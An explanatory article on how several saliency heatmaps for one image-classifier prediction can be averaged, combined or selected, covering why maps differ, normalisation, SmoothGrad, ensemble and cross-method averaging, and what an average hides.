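# Summarising several saliency heatmaps into one: averaging, combining or selecting a primary map

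## Why one prediction can have several heatmaps

A saliency map, or heatmap, scores each pixel or region of an input by how much it mattered to a model's output, and shows the scores as colour. The input is usually a photograph or a medical scan. The model is usually an image classifier, which is a neural network that computes a raw score (a logit) for each class, converts the logits into probabilities and outputs the most likely class. Researchers and engineers use heatmaps to debug these models and to explain individual predictions to other people.

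A single prediction usually has several possible heatmaps. Dozens of methods compute them, many have settings or random steps, and an image may contain several things that would each have led to the same prediction. Most displays show only one map, so someone has to average the candidates, combine them in another way, or pick one. Which option makes sense depends on why the maps differ.

### Four attribution methods

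An attribution method is a procedure that computes a saliency map. In this section, $x$ is the input, $x_i$ is its $i$-th pixel value and $f_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$.

The *input gradient* is the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel, $\partial f_c(x)/\partial x_i$. It measures how much the logit would change if that pixel changed very slightly. Computing it takes one backward pass, but it can miss a pixel that matters a lot. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives a one-variable example. The function $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$ rises from 0 at $x=0$ to about 0.993 at $x=1$, yet its gradient at $x=1$ is only about 0.034. The feature is responsible for the whole score, but it looks nearly irrelevant because the curve has flattened out.

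*Integrated Gradients* compares the input with a baseline $x'$, such as a black or blurred image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x;x')=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores sum to $f_c(x)-f_c(x')$, so the method splits the whole difference from the baseline among the pixels. In the flattened example, the scores sum to the full 0.993.

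*Grad-CAM* works at the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids of activations, $A^1, A^2, \dots$, known as feature maps. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over the grid's $Z$ positions, adds the grids up, and sets negative values to zero:

$$L_c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big),\qquad \alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

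The result is a blurry map, which software then enlarges to the size of the image.

*Occlusion* needs no gradients. It covers a patch $p$ of the picture with grey or some other filler, records the drop $f_c(x)-f_c(x\text{ with }p\text{ covered})$, and repeats this across the picture.

### Where the maps come from

Different methods can highlight different parts of even a simple image. The online textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* uses a photograph of a dog with a book, which a standard network classified as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The input gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, both highlighted the dog and some areas around the book. Grad-CAM highlighted only the area of the book.

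A single method can produce several maps too. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) distinguishes this case from disagreement between methods and from differences between models. SHAP divides credit among features by a rule from game theory, and the study found that drawing a new random sample of background data changed the explanation even when the trained model and the query stayed the same. Changing a method's settings can also change the map. Sarpong and Commey review work reporting that Integrated Gradients can give most features opposite signs depending on whether the baseline is all zeros or an average image. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) cites earlier work on occlusion in which changing the size of the grey square shifted the focus of the heatmap.

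Heatmaps for one prediction can also differ because training the model involves chance. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in one random factor: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or the units randomly switched off during training. They compared maps only between networks of near-equal accuracy that predicted the same class for the same input, and measured how many top-scoring features each pair of maps shared. Even under these conditions, the maps could differ. Changing the starting weights generally gave the lowest overlap on tabular data, while the choice of random factor mattered less on two image datasets. Apicella and colleagues note that low overlap does not prove that two networks compute their answers by different mechanisms.

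Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how far the highlighted area moved between an early and a late stage of training in three chest X-ray classifiers. They used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, and two methods related to Grad-CAM. Under LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the steadiest maps, with an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. Under Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 had the steadiest maps, with 0.690 against 0.643 for InceptionV3. ResNet50V2 came last under both. Elangovan and Ting conclude that developers should find out before deployment which networks keep steady maps under several methods, instead of merging disagreeing maps afterwards. Two closely related methods and one task are weak evidence for such broad advice, but the result does show that testing with a single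 method is not enough to establish that a network's maps are stable.

Some procedures produce several maps on purpose. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (Byra and Skibbe, 2025) searches for a small mask such that the network still recognises the image when everything outside the mask is blurred. It then repeats the search with a penalty for overlapping earlier masks. The second mask sometimes landed on the object's usual surroundings instead of the object. Even without the penalty, a different random start could lead to a different, equally plausible mask. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) similarly reports that about 30% of the images tested had more than one sufficient region, meaning a part of the image that alone keeps the prediction at 90% or more of its original confidence.

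The last source of multiple heatmaps is the list of classes, because each class has its own logit and so its own map. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) distinguish the question "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and from the broader "Why dog?". A map that highlights fur texture may help explain husky against shih-tzu but be irrelevant to dog against cat. Maps for different classes can still look alike. *CASE* (2025) compares the top 5% of pixels for a network's first and second choice of class, and finds that Grad-CAM frequently fails to separate them, especially on ResNet and VGG networks.

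### Same quantity or different question

Sarpong and Commey offer a way to sort these cases by describing each attribution method in terms of five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline (reference input) the method compares the input with, which path it follows between the two, how it perturbs the input, and what quantity it conserves while passing credit back through the layers. Their first principle is that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the first four choices, and otherwise reflects the differences in those choices.

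The model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$ is a small example. Integrated Gradients with baseline $(0,0)$ gives each feature a credit of ½. With baseline $(1,0)$ it gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, since only $x_2$ changes between the baseline and the input. Both results are correct for their baselines. Their mean, (¼, ¾), is the exact expected credit when the baseline is equally likely to be either of the two, not an improved estimate of either result. Averaging the maps is appropriate for someone who wants that expected credit.

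Before anyone reports that two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey want to know whether both explain the same output score, over the same units (pixels or larger regions), with the same baseline and the same notion of absence. They also want to know how far each method's result is from the one it would give with a larger computing budget. The methods disagree in substance only if none of these factors accounts for the difference.

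The principle is somewhat too strict. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) study methods that mask features in the same way and differ only in how they credit interactions between features. They prove that the gap between two such methods is a weighted sum of interaction terms. In their toy model $3x_1x_2+x_3+2x_4$, where $x_2$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, one measure gives $x_1$ no credit because its effects cancel on average, and another gives it the full $3x_1x_2$. Once $x_2$ is fixed, the two agree. The mismatch therefore reveals that $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact in the model. But we can draw this conclusion only if we know exactly which choice differs between the methods, and off-the-shelf heatmap methods tend to differ in several.

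The test gives fairly clear results for the different sources of multiple maps. Reruns with new noise or samples estimate the same quantity, so their spread is estimation error, which averaging reduces. Maps from separately trained networks address the same question, but the networks are different functions, so a merged map describes the pool and may not describe any single network in it. Maps for two classes explain two different scores, so they fail the first check. Byra and Skibbe's successive masks differ because the overlap penalty is designed to separate them, so averaging them would treat intended differences as noise.

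Occlusion at several patch sizes falls in between. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) describes a procedure that covers squares of 3, 17 and 65 pixels a side around each pixel and takes the mean drop in the predicted score. Strictly, each patch size is a different perturbation and so addresses a different question, but the merged number is still easy to interpret as the average effect of covering a pixel's surroundings at three scales. Whether anyone can state what the merged number measures seems a more useful test of a merger than whether the heatmaps address the same question.

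### The 2022 study of disagreement

The idea that comparability comes first is fairly recent. Earlier work by Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) started from how practitioners use explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, they interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. Interviewees cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought that the raw values of different methods were not directly comparable. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures and applied all six to image explanations from LIME and KernelSHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on masked copies of the input. KernelSHAP does the same with weights chosen to yield Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of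 dividing credit among features.

| Measure | What it computes | LIME against KernelSHAP, images |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ features that both maps have in common | 0.9535 |
| Rank agreement | Share in common and at the same rank | 0.8478 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common and with the same sign | 0.9218 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in common, with the same rank and sign | 0.8193 |
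| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the rankings over chosen features | 0.8977 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both maps put in the same order | 0.9302 |

These figures are high. On the same network, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, which is almost no correlation. Krishna and colleagues suggested that granularity might be responsible, since LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of the image and the gradient methods scored single pixels. But the methods also compute their scores differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of granularity. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to masked copies of the image, while SmoothGrad averages local sensitivities and Integrated Gradients splits up the difference in output from a baseline.

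Their own results on tabular data point to the second explanation. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features each, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which both measure sensitivity, consistently agreed with each other. So did gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients, which both measure contributions. Gradient-times-input is a one-step approximation of Integrated Gradients when the baseline is zero. The sensitivity methods consistently disagreed with the contribution methods.

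A separate online study examined how 25 participants (the paper's introduction gives 24), about half from universities, settled such conflicts. Each saw five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions, shown as bar charts rather than heatmaps. In 68% of responses, participants judged that the pair mostly or completely disagreed, even though Krishna and colleagues had picked, for each pair of methods, the defendant on whom the two rankings correlated best. Participants who preferred one explanation often cited the method's theory or publication date (33%) or a match with their own intuition (32%). One participant answered, "I would combine both".

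Fourteen participants said they met disagreements in their daily work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm or good documentation, five named no way of resolving the conflict, and two would use a measure of fidelity. With so few people, these figures are best read as an illustration, but they make it hard to believe that an established procedure existed in 2022.

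### Fidelity tests and the pointing game

Fidelity is how well a map's ranking of regions predicts the effect of removing or keeping them on the model's output. Two tests measure this without human labels. The *deletion* test blanks out pixels from the highest-scoring down and plots the class probability as it falls, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The *insertion* test starts with a blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a larger area is better.

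Insertion and deletion tests have a serious weakness. An image with many pixels missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may collapse because the input is strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered. The scores also depend on what fills the gaps. A test called ROAR (remove and retrain) addresses the first problem by deleting the top-ranked pixels throughout the training set, training a new network and comparing its loss of accuracy with the loss after random deletion. This takes a lot of computation, and the new network is not the one whose prediction needed explaining. Elisha and colleagues add that insertion and deletion track only one class's score, so they don't show whether a map separates that class from a close rival. Different tests can also produce conflicting rankings. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which the method ranked highest by one fidelity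 measure often ranked lowest by another.

In the *pointing game*, a map scores a hit if its highest point falls on the object that people marked in the image. This tests whether a map looks right to people, not its fidelity to the network. If the network in the greyhound example really did rely on the book, an accurate map would fail. The test also works poorly for some kinds of map. Byra and Skibbe note that a mask often has no single highest point, and that a mask tracing the object's border can score zero. They instead counted how often at least half of the mask lay inside the object.

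Because no test supplies the correct map, someone who has several maps but can show only one must choose a rule for summarising them. The simplest rule is to average the maps pixel by pixel, usually after normalising them to a common range or total. Other rules take the maximum at each pixel, keep only the areas where the maps agree, or merge the maps' rankings. A quality score, such as the result of a deletion test, can set each map's weight or select a single map. When the maps belong to competing classes, the selection can instead be based on a decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model's answer changes from one class to another.

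## Averaging heatmaps and what the average explains

To average several heatmaps, we first rescale them to a common range or total, then add up the scores at each pixel and divide by the number of maps. For $J$ rescaled maps $E_1,\dots,E_J$ of one image, the average is

$$\bar E=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}E_j$$

The rescaling matters because maps can come in very different units. For example, an image with two pixels might have the maps $(8, 2)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$, whose totals are 10 and 1. Their raw mean is $(4.05, 1.45)$, which gives the first pixel 74% of the total, close to the 80% it has in the first map, so the second map has hardly any influence. If we divide each map by its total, the maps become $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$. Their mean is then $(0.45, 0.55)$, and the second pixel has the higher value.

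In *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, Rieger and Hansen (2019) rescaled each map to a total of one in this way, assuming that all their attribution methods were equally good. The average depends on the rescaling used. In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) divided each list of feature scores by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared scores. This gives spread-out maps more influence on the average. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a map with its whole score on one pixel has a total of 1 after this step, while a completely even map has a total of 224.

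Negative scores can cancel positive ones and leave a small total, so dividing by the total inflates the map. For example, $(0.5, -0.4)$ has a total of 0.1 and becomes $(5, -4)$. Rieger and Hansen kept only the positive scores in their main experiment and report that this made a negligible difference to their measurements. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that a few pixels often have much higher gradients than the rest, which can leave the displayed heatmap almost entirely black. They capped the scores at the 99th percentile to prevent this.

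### Why the average beats the typical map

Rieger and Hansen give a short proof that averaging helps. They suppose that each image has a true map $T$, and define the error of a map as the sum of its squared differences from $T$, written $\lVert E_j-T\rVert^2$. Each difference splits into two parts:

$$E_j-T=(E_j-\bar E)+(\bar E-T)$$

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus a cross term, $2(E_j-\bar E)\cdot(\bar E-T)$. When we average over the $J$ maps, the cross term disappears, because the deviations $E_j-\bar E$ sum to zero. What remains is

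$$\underbrace{\frac1J\sum_j\lVert E_j-T\rVert^2}_{\text{members' mean error}}=\underbrace{\lVert\bar E-T\rVert^2}_{\text{average's error}}+\underbrace{\frac1J\sum_j\lVert E_j-\bar E\rVert^2}_{\text{spread between members}}$$

The spread cannot be negative, so the average map's error is never larger than the mean error of the individual maps. The two errors are equal only if all the maps are identical.

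For example, let the true map be $(1, 0)$ and the two members $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.6, 0.4)$. Their errors are $0.2^2+0.2^2=0.08$ and $0.4^2+0.4^2=0.32$, with a mean of 0.20. The average map is $(0.7, 0.3)$, with an error of 0.18. Each member differs from the average by 0.1 at both pixels, so the spread is 0.02. The mean error equals the average map's error plus the spread, $0.20=0.18+0.02$.

The average beats the typical member here, but it is much worse than the first map. Both members put too little on the first pixel, so their average does too. If the true map had been $(0.7, 0.3)$, the same two members would each have an error of 0.02 and their average would be exactly right. The spread is 0.02 in both cases. It measures how much averaging improves on a typical member, not how far the average is from the truth.

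How much averaging helps depends on whether the maps' errors differ. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, averaging $J$ maps divides the expected error by $J$. If the errors are equal in size and have a correlation of $r$ between any two maps, the expected error falls to $r+(1-r)/J$ times that of a single map, so adding more maps can never reduce it below $r$ times the single-map error.

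The bigger difficulty is that the equation holds for any $T$, even a random pattern, so it is not evidence that a true map exists or that the members approximate it. Rieger and Hansen introduce $T$ as a hypothesis and call the spread "epistemic uncertainty", meaning uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. That term describes reruns of one sampling method well, because $T$ is then the map that infinitely many samples would give. It describes the spread between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients poorly, because the first measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution, so no single $T$ is the right target for both.

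### Testing the average on ImageNet networks

An average might do well on a fidelity test regardless of the status of the true map. Rieger and Hansen tested this with five image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They averaged maps from five methods: the input gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network. They scored every map with a deletion test that removes segments of the image, about 300 in all, instead of single pixels. The score is the area above the curve, so higher is better.

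| Network | Mean of the five methods | Best single method | Average map | Average divided by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 76.5 | 78.7 (Grad-CAM) | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| ResNet101 | 76.9 | 77.8 (Grad-CAM) | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet50 | 77.9 | 80.9 (Guided Backpropagation) | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| VGG19 | 83.1 | 86.1 (Grad-CAM) | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | 73.8 | 75.0 (SmoothGrad) | 76.7 | 76.7 |

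The plain average scored above every individual method on four networks, with the largest lead on ResNet101 (81.1 against 77.8). On ResNet50 it tied with Guided Backpropagation at 80.9. These results are better than the proof guarantees, since the proof concerns squared error and only shows that the average improves on the typical member. On ResNet101, the average of any two methods also scored higher than the mean of their individual scores.

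The strongest practical argument for averaging is probably that the best single method changed from network to network. Always using Grad-CAM would have scored 2.4 points below the averaged heatmap on ResNet50 and 3.2 points below it on Xception. Averaging protects against choosing a poor method when nobody has tested the methods on that network.

The advantage of averaging was smaller for small networks trained on handwritten digits and on thumbnail pictures of clothing. Rieger and Hansen removed random sets of pixels and checked whether the drop in output matched the sum of the removed pixels' scores. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* reports that the average did best on clothing but only matched Guided Backpropagation on digits. Rieger and Hansen suspect that simple tasks leave less uncertainty for averaging to remove.

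They also compared the maps with the regions that ten people had marked as important in 90 photographs. On ResNet101, the average of all five methods had a cosine similarity of 0.63 with the human markings, the same as SmoothGrad alone. An average of only SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM reached 0.69. The other three methods scored between 0.42 and 0.45 and pulled the five-method average down, because equal weighting assumes that all methods are equally good. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) reports that optimised weights gave more robust maps than the plain mean.

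The last column of the table shows a variant that reduces the score of pixels on which the methods disagree. At each pixel $i$, it divides the average by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the methods' scores, plus a constant $\epsilon$:

$$E^{\text{var}}_i=\frac{\bar E_i}{\sigma_i+\epsilon}$$

The constant prevents division by zero, but it also affects how pixels rank. Suppose that two methods give pixel A scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and pixel B scores of 0.10 and 0.12. The means are 0.7 and 0.11, and the standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.01. With $\epsilon=0.01$, A gets $0.7/0.21\approx3.3$ and B gets $0.11/0.02=5.5$, so B ranks above A even though both methods score A much higher. Rieger and Hansen set $\epsilon$ to ten times the mean standard deviation, after trying multiples of one, ten and a hundred. In the example, that gives $\epsilon=1.05$, and A gets 0.56 against B's 0.10. But a constant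 this large also makes the correction mild, which may be why the variant never beat the plain average by more than half a point.

In *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, Rieger and Hansen (2020) add that when an attacker invisibly alters an image to change its heatmap, the averaged map changes less than the maps from single methods.

### Averaging over noisy copies of an image

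A good score on a removal test does not settle what an averaged heatmap is a map *of*. The answer depends on what varies between the members, and it is clearest for SmoothGrad. This method adds random noise to the image $n$ times, computes the input gradient for each noisy copy, and averages the results:

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f_c(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

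Smilkov and colleagues motivated averaging with a small experiment. They gradually changed an image in a fixed direction, by so little that the first and last versions looked the same to a person. The network classified every version correctly, yet the derivative for a single pixel fluctuated sharply. They concluded that the gradient at any one point is less meaningful than an average over nearby points.

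As $n$ grows, the average approaches the expected gradient. Differentiation is linear, so we can swap it with the expectation:

$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla f_c(x+\varepsilon)\big]=\nabla_x\,\mathbb E\big[f_c(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary gradient of a different function, the logit averaged over all noisy versions of $x$. SmoothGrad therefore gives the exact gradient map of a smoothed model, apart from sampling error. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, similarly describe SmoothGrad as explaining a smoothed approximation of a possibly noisy decision boundary.

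A one-pixel model shows why averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input can be useful. Let $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$. The sine term never changes the output by more than 0.01, but it makes the gradient, $1+10\cos(1000x)$, vary between −9 and 11. Averaging over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 multiplies the sine term's contribution to the gradient by $e^{-50}$. The averaged gradient is almost exactly 1, which is a much better summary of how the output depends on $x$.

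The same smoothing would also remove a sharp dependence that the network really has. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell in advance whether the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map are meaningless or reflect how the network classifies. They had no correct maps to compare with, so they judged the results by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad consistently gave more coherent maps than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes SmoothGrad's maps as much clearer than the plain gradient's but slightly less precise about the exact input.

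Averaging more SmoothGrad samples reduces the estimation error, though Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50. The noise level $\sigma$ determines which smoothed model the map explains, so more samples can't make up for a poor choice of $\sigma$. Smilkov and colleagues found that maps usually looked best with noise of 10% to 20% of the image's range of pixel values, though the ideal level varied between images. If we average SmoothGrad maps made at two noise levels, we get the gradient of the average of the two smoothed models.

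Noise can also push pixels outside their valid range. A black pixel becomes darker than black in half of the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the graininess that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these invalid images, and estimates its share at up to 12.62%. Keeping every copy within the valid range avoids the problem, but the distribution of the noise then depends on the pixel's value, so the average is no longer exactly the gradient of one smoothed function.

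Two common processing steps also break the equality. If the software takes absolute values before averaging, gradients of +1 and −1 average to 1, even though the smoothed model's gradient is 0. If it rescales each noisy copy's map first, it changes how much each copy counts in the average. Both steps are harmless when done after averaging.

### Averaging over trained networks

NoiseGrad adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image. Each noisy set of weights is a slightly different network, so the result is an average over models. FusionGrad combines NoiseGrad with SmoothGrad. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) treats both methods as closely related to SmoothGrad.

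Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, worked out what such an average explains. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights $W$ instead of one fixed setting. Each draw of weights gives a different function $f_W$, and so a different map of the same image. Suppose that the attribution method is a linear operation $\mathcal T_x$ on the function, and that the operation itself does not depend on the weights. Then

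$$\mathbb E_W\big[\mathcal T_x[f_W](x)\big]=\mathcal T_x\big[\mathbb E_W[f_W]\big](x)$$

Averaging the maps gives the same result as computing one map for the average output. Bykov and colleagues prove this for the gradient, Integrated Gradients, and the simplest form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers. Their proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. The gradient is undefined at the kinks in these functions, so the result holds for all inputs except a set of probability zero.

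The theorem saves a lot of memory because a computer can compute one map at a time and average them, rather than hold all the sampled networks at once to explain the mean output directly. Bykov and colleagues found that about 100 samples were enough for a rough estimate of the uncertainty in the explanation.

The theorem also implies that someone who wants to explain an ensemble's mean output should average the raw maps and normalise afterwards, if at all. Suppose the two maps from the start of this section are gradients of two networks, with logits $f_1=8x_1+2x_2$ and $f_2=0.1x_1+0.9x_2$. The ensemble's mean logit is $4.05x_1+1.45x_2$, and its gradient is $(4.05, 1.45)$, the same raw mean that seemed lopsided before. The first network dominates the map because it dominates the ensemble's output. If we normalise the maps before averaging, we get $(0.45, 0.55)$ and report the wrong pixel as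 the more important one.

The linearity requirement also means that Integrated Gradients needs the same baseline for every network. For the same reason, if an ensemble averages its members' probabilities rather than their logits, as many do, the maps should explain probabilities too. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by activations inside each network and then sets negative values to zero. We can still average Grad-CAM maps, but the result is generally not the Grad-CAM map of any model.

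Even where the theorem applies, averaging maps over sampled weights may not change the result much. Bykov and colleagues trained a network to detect cancer in tissue images and tested how well its maps separated the annotated cancer cells from the rest. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. The average of the maps from sampled weights scored 0.664, compared with 0.653 for the map from a single network with the mean weights. They also warn that the average map can hide several distinct groups of maps.

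In *Improving Explanations of Image Classifiers*, Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022) report clearer gains from averaging heatmaps over separately trained networks. They trained groups of image classifiers with different random starting weights for tasks such as judging the length of a bird's bill, and compared the centre of each heatmap with the bill position that people had marked. For five attribution methods and two network designs, the centre of the averaged map was closer to the marked position than the centres of the individual maps were on average. For skin lesions, averaging also increased the maps' overlap with regions outlined by dermatologists. The benefit levelled off as they added more networks.

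Averaged heatmaps also outperformed those from a single network trained on all the data when each member was trained on only part of the data or on a random resample. This is a stricter test than comparing the average with a typical member, because a developer would otherwise have used the single network.

These tests measure agreement with people rather than fidelity to a network. The ensemble was also a better classifier than its members, with an AUC of 0.86 on the skin images against 0.82 for the individual networks. Part of the improvement in the heatmaps may therefore come from explaining a better classifier. This is an advantage if a hospital uses the whole ensemble, but if it uses only one member and shows the ensemble's heatmap, that network may look more sensible than it is.

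Ley and colleagues wanted explanations that would stay the same if a developer retrained the model. For each of five financial datasets, they trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random seed, grouped some of them into ensembles, and measured how many top features two ensembles had in common. The ensembles agreed with each other more than single networks did. Two techniques that need less computation also helped: adding noise to each network's weights, and sampling further networks along low-error paths between two trained ones. Combining the two improved agreement up to five times as much as ordinary ensembling did with the same number of trained networks.

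Averaging itself produces some of this agreement. If half of all trained networks relied only on one feature, with the map $(1, 0)$, and the other half only on another, with the map $(0, 1)$, any two large ensembles would have average maps close to $(0.5, 0.5)$ and agree almost perfectly. That map correctly describes the mean output of either ensemble, but each individual network relies on only one feature. Ley and colleagues' method makes sense because it uses the ensemble in place of a single network, so the predictions and the explanation both come from the ensemble.

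### Averaging over attribution methods

Neither of these interpretations applies when the heatmaps come from different attribution methods run on one network. With only one network, there is no mean output for the average to explain. The methods also measure different quantities.

The first term of $f(x_1,x_2)=(1-e^{-5x_1})+0.5x_2$ is Sarpong and Commey's flattened curve, so the gradient at $(1, 1)$ is only about $(0.03, 0.5)$. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives $(0.99, 0.5)$. The two maps have different units, because the gradient is a change in output per unit of input and Integrated Gradients is an amount of output. If we rescale each map to sum to one, they become $(0.06, 0.94)$ and $(0.67, 0.33)$, and their mean is $(0.36, 0.64)$.

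The 0.36 is halfway between the first feature's share of the sensitivity and its share of the contribution, so it measures neither. It would change if we added a third method or counted one of the two twice. $(0.36, 0.64)$ is not the gradient map or the Integrated Gradients map for any of the model's outputs. A viewer who sees only the average would conclude that the second feature matters more, although the first contributed about twice as much to the score.

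Averaging over methods is easier to justify when they estimate the same quantity in different ways, such as two sampling schemes for the same Shapley values. Otherwise the justification has to be empirical. Rieger and Hansen's results suggest that the average predicts well which segments will lower the output when removed. This is useful for ranking regions, but the values on such a map don't measure anything else about the network.

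### Averaging over different types of model

Some proposals vary the model and the attribution method together. Vascotto and colleagues trained a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest (a large set of decision trees) and a neural network on the same table of data, explained each with its own attribution method, and averaged the explanations. They hoped the average would be more trustworthy than any single explanation. To test its robustness, they changed each input slightly and measured the rank correlation between the old and new explanations.

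| Dataset | Average | Neural network | Random forest | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 74.6 | 85.0 | 88.7 | 61.1 |
| Bank | 65.8 | 78.7 | 73.5 | 52.3 |
| HELOC (home loans) | 77.9 | 84.2 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| Cancer | 84.9 | 98.4 | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| White wine | 66.7 | 93.0 | 66.6 | 69.6 |

The average was less robust than the neural network's own explanation on all five datasets. Vascotto and colleagues still call the average a conservative and trustworthy explainer, because its robustness remains acceptable and it takes all three models into account. But anyone who uses the neural network for predictions would get a less robust explanation that is partly about two other models.

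When one of the three models predicts the opposite class, Vascotto and colleagues reverse the signs of its scores before averaging, so that all three explanations refer to the same class. On the Adult dataset, the models disagreed on 198 of 1,000 test cases, and in each of those the average included scores from a model that had predicted the other class. They also point out that scores of $(v, v, -2v)$ for one feature average to zero, even though the feature is important to all three models.

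Models that make the same prediction can have very different explanations. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression (a linear model) on 24 tabular datasets. The study compared the models' SHAP explanations by rank correlation, using only cases where all five models predicted the same class. The mean correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models, but only 0.415 between a tree-based model and the linear one. Across all pairs, 35.4% had a correlation below 0.5, and 76.8% differed in at least one of their top three features.

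According to Thackshanaramana, the difference arises because a linear model cannot represent interactions between features. Its SHAP score for a feature is the feature's weight times the distance of the feature's value from its mean, whatever values the other features take. A tree-based model can learn that one feature matters only in combination with another, and its scores reflect this, so more data would not remove the difference.

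In one of the study's examples, five models all predict that a defendant in the COMPAS dataset is at high risk of reoffending. For the tree-based model XGBoost, the main factor is prior convictions (0.38), followed by age (0.24). For the logistic regression, it is age (0.42), followed by prior convictions (0.29). Averaging these two explanations would give prior convictions 0.335 and age 0.33, which are so close that they obscure each model's main factor. A defendant who received the average would get a wrong account of the decision, whichever of the two models the court used.

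Averaging only over models of the same type may not be safe either. In a separate comparison, pairs of small neural networks had a mean correlation of 0.552, not much above the 0.509 between neural networks and tree-based models. These results come from SHAP on tabular data and may not carry over to image heatmaps, but the maps from Apicella and colleagues' image networks could also differ from one another.

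A cross-model average is thus better evidence about what models in general can learn from the data than about the one model in use. Thackshanaramana proposes recognising the exceptions by the mean correlation between all pairs of models' explanations for a single case. The explanation of a fifth model agreed with those of four others 89.2% of the time when the four had a mean correlation above 0.7, and 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. When the correlation is high, the average probably resembles the explanation of the model in use, though anyone with access to that model could compute its map directly.

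## What an averaged heatmap leaves out

Averaging replaces several scores for each pixel with one, so very different sets of heatmaps can have the same average. This happens even when the average has an exact meaning. For example, the average of an ensemble's gradient maps explains the ensemble's mean output. A viewer who sees only the average can't tell which regions were highlighted together in the same map and which were alternatives, whether positive and negative scores cancelled, or how much the maps disagreed.

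### Alternatives that look like joint causes

An averaged heatmap may not show whether a network needs two regions together or can use either one alone. Suppose an image has four regions, and two maps of it are $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0)$. Their average is $(0.5,0.5,0,0)$, which is also the average of two identical maps of $(0.5,0.5,0,0)$. The two different maps would suit a network that can recognise the object from region 1 alone or region 2 alone, while the identical maps would suit a network that needs both. If someone covered region 1, only the first network would keep its prediction.

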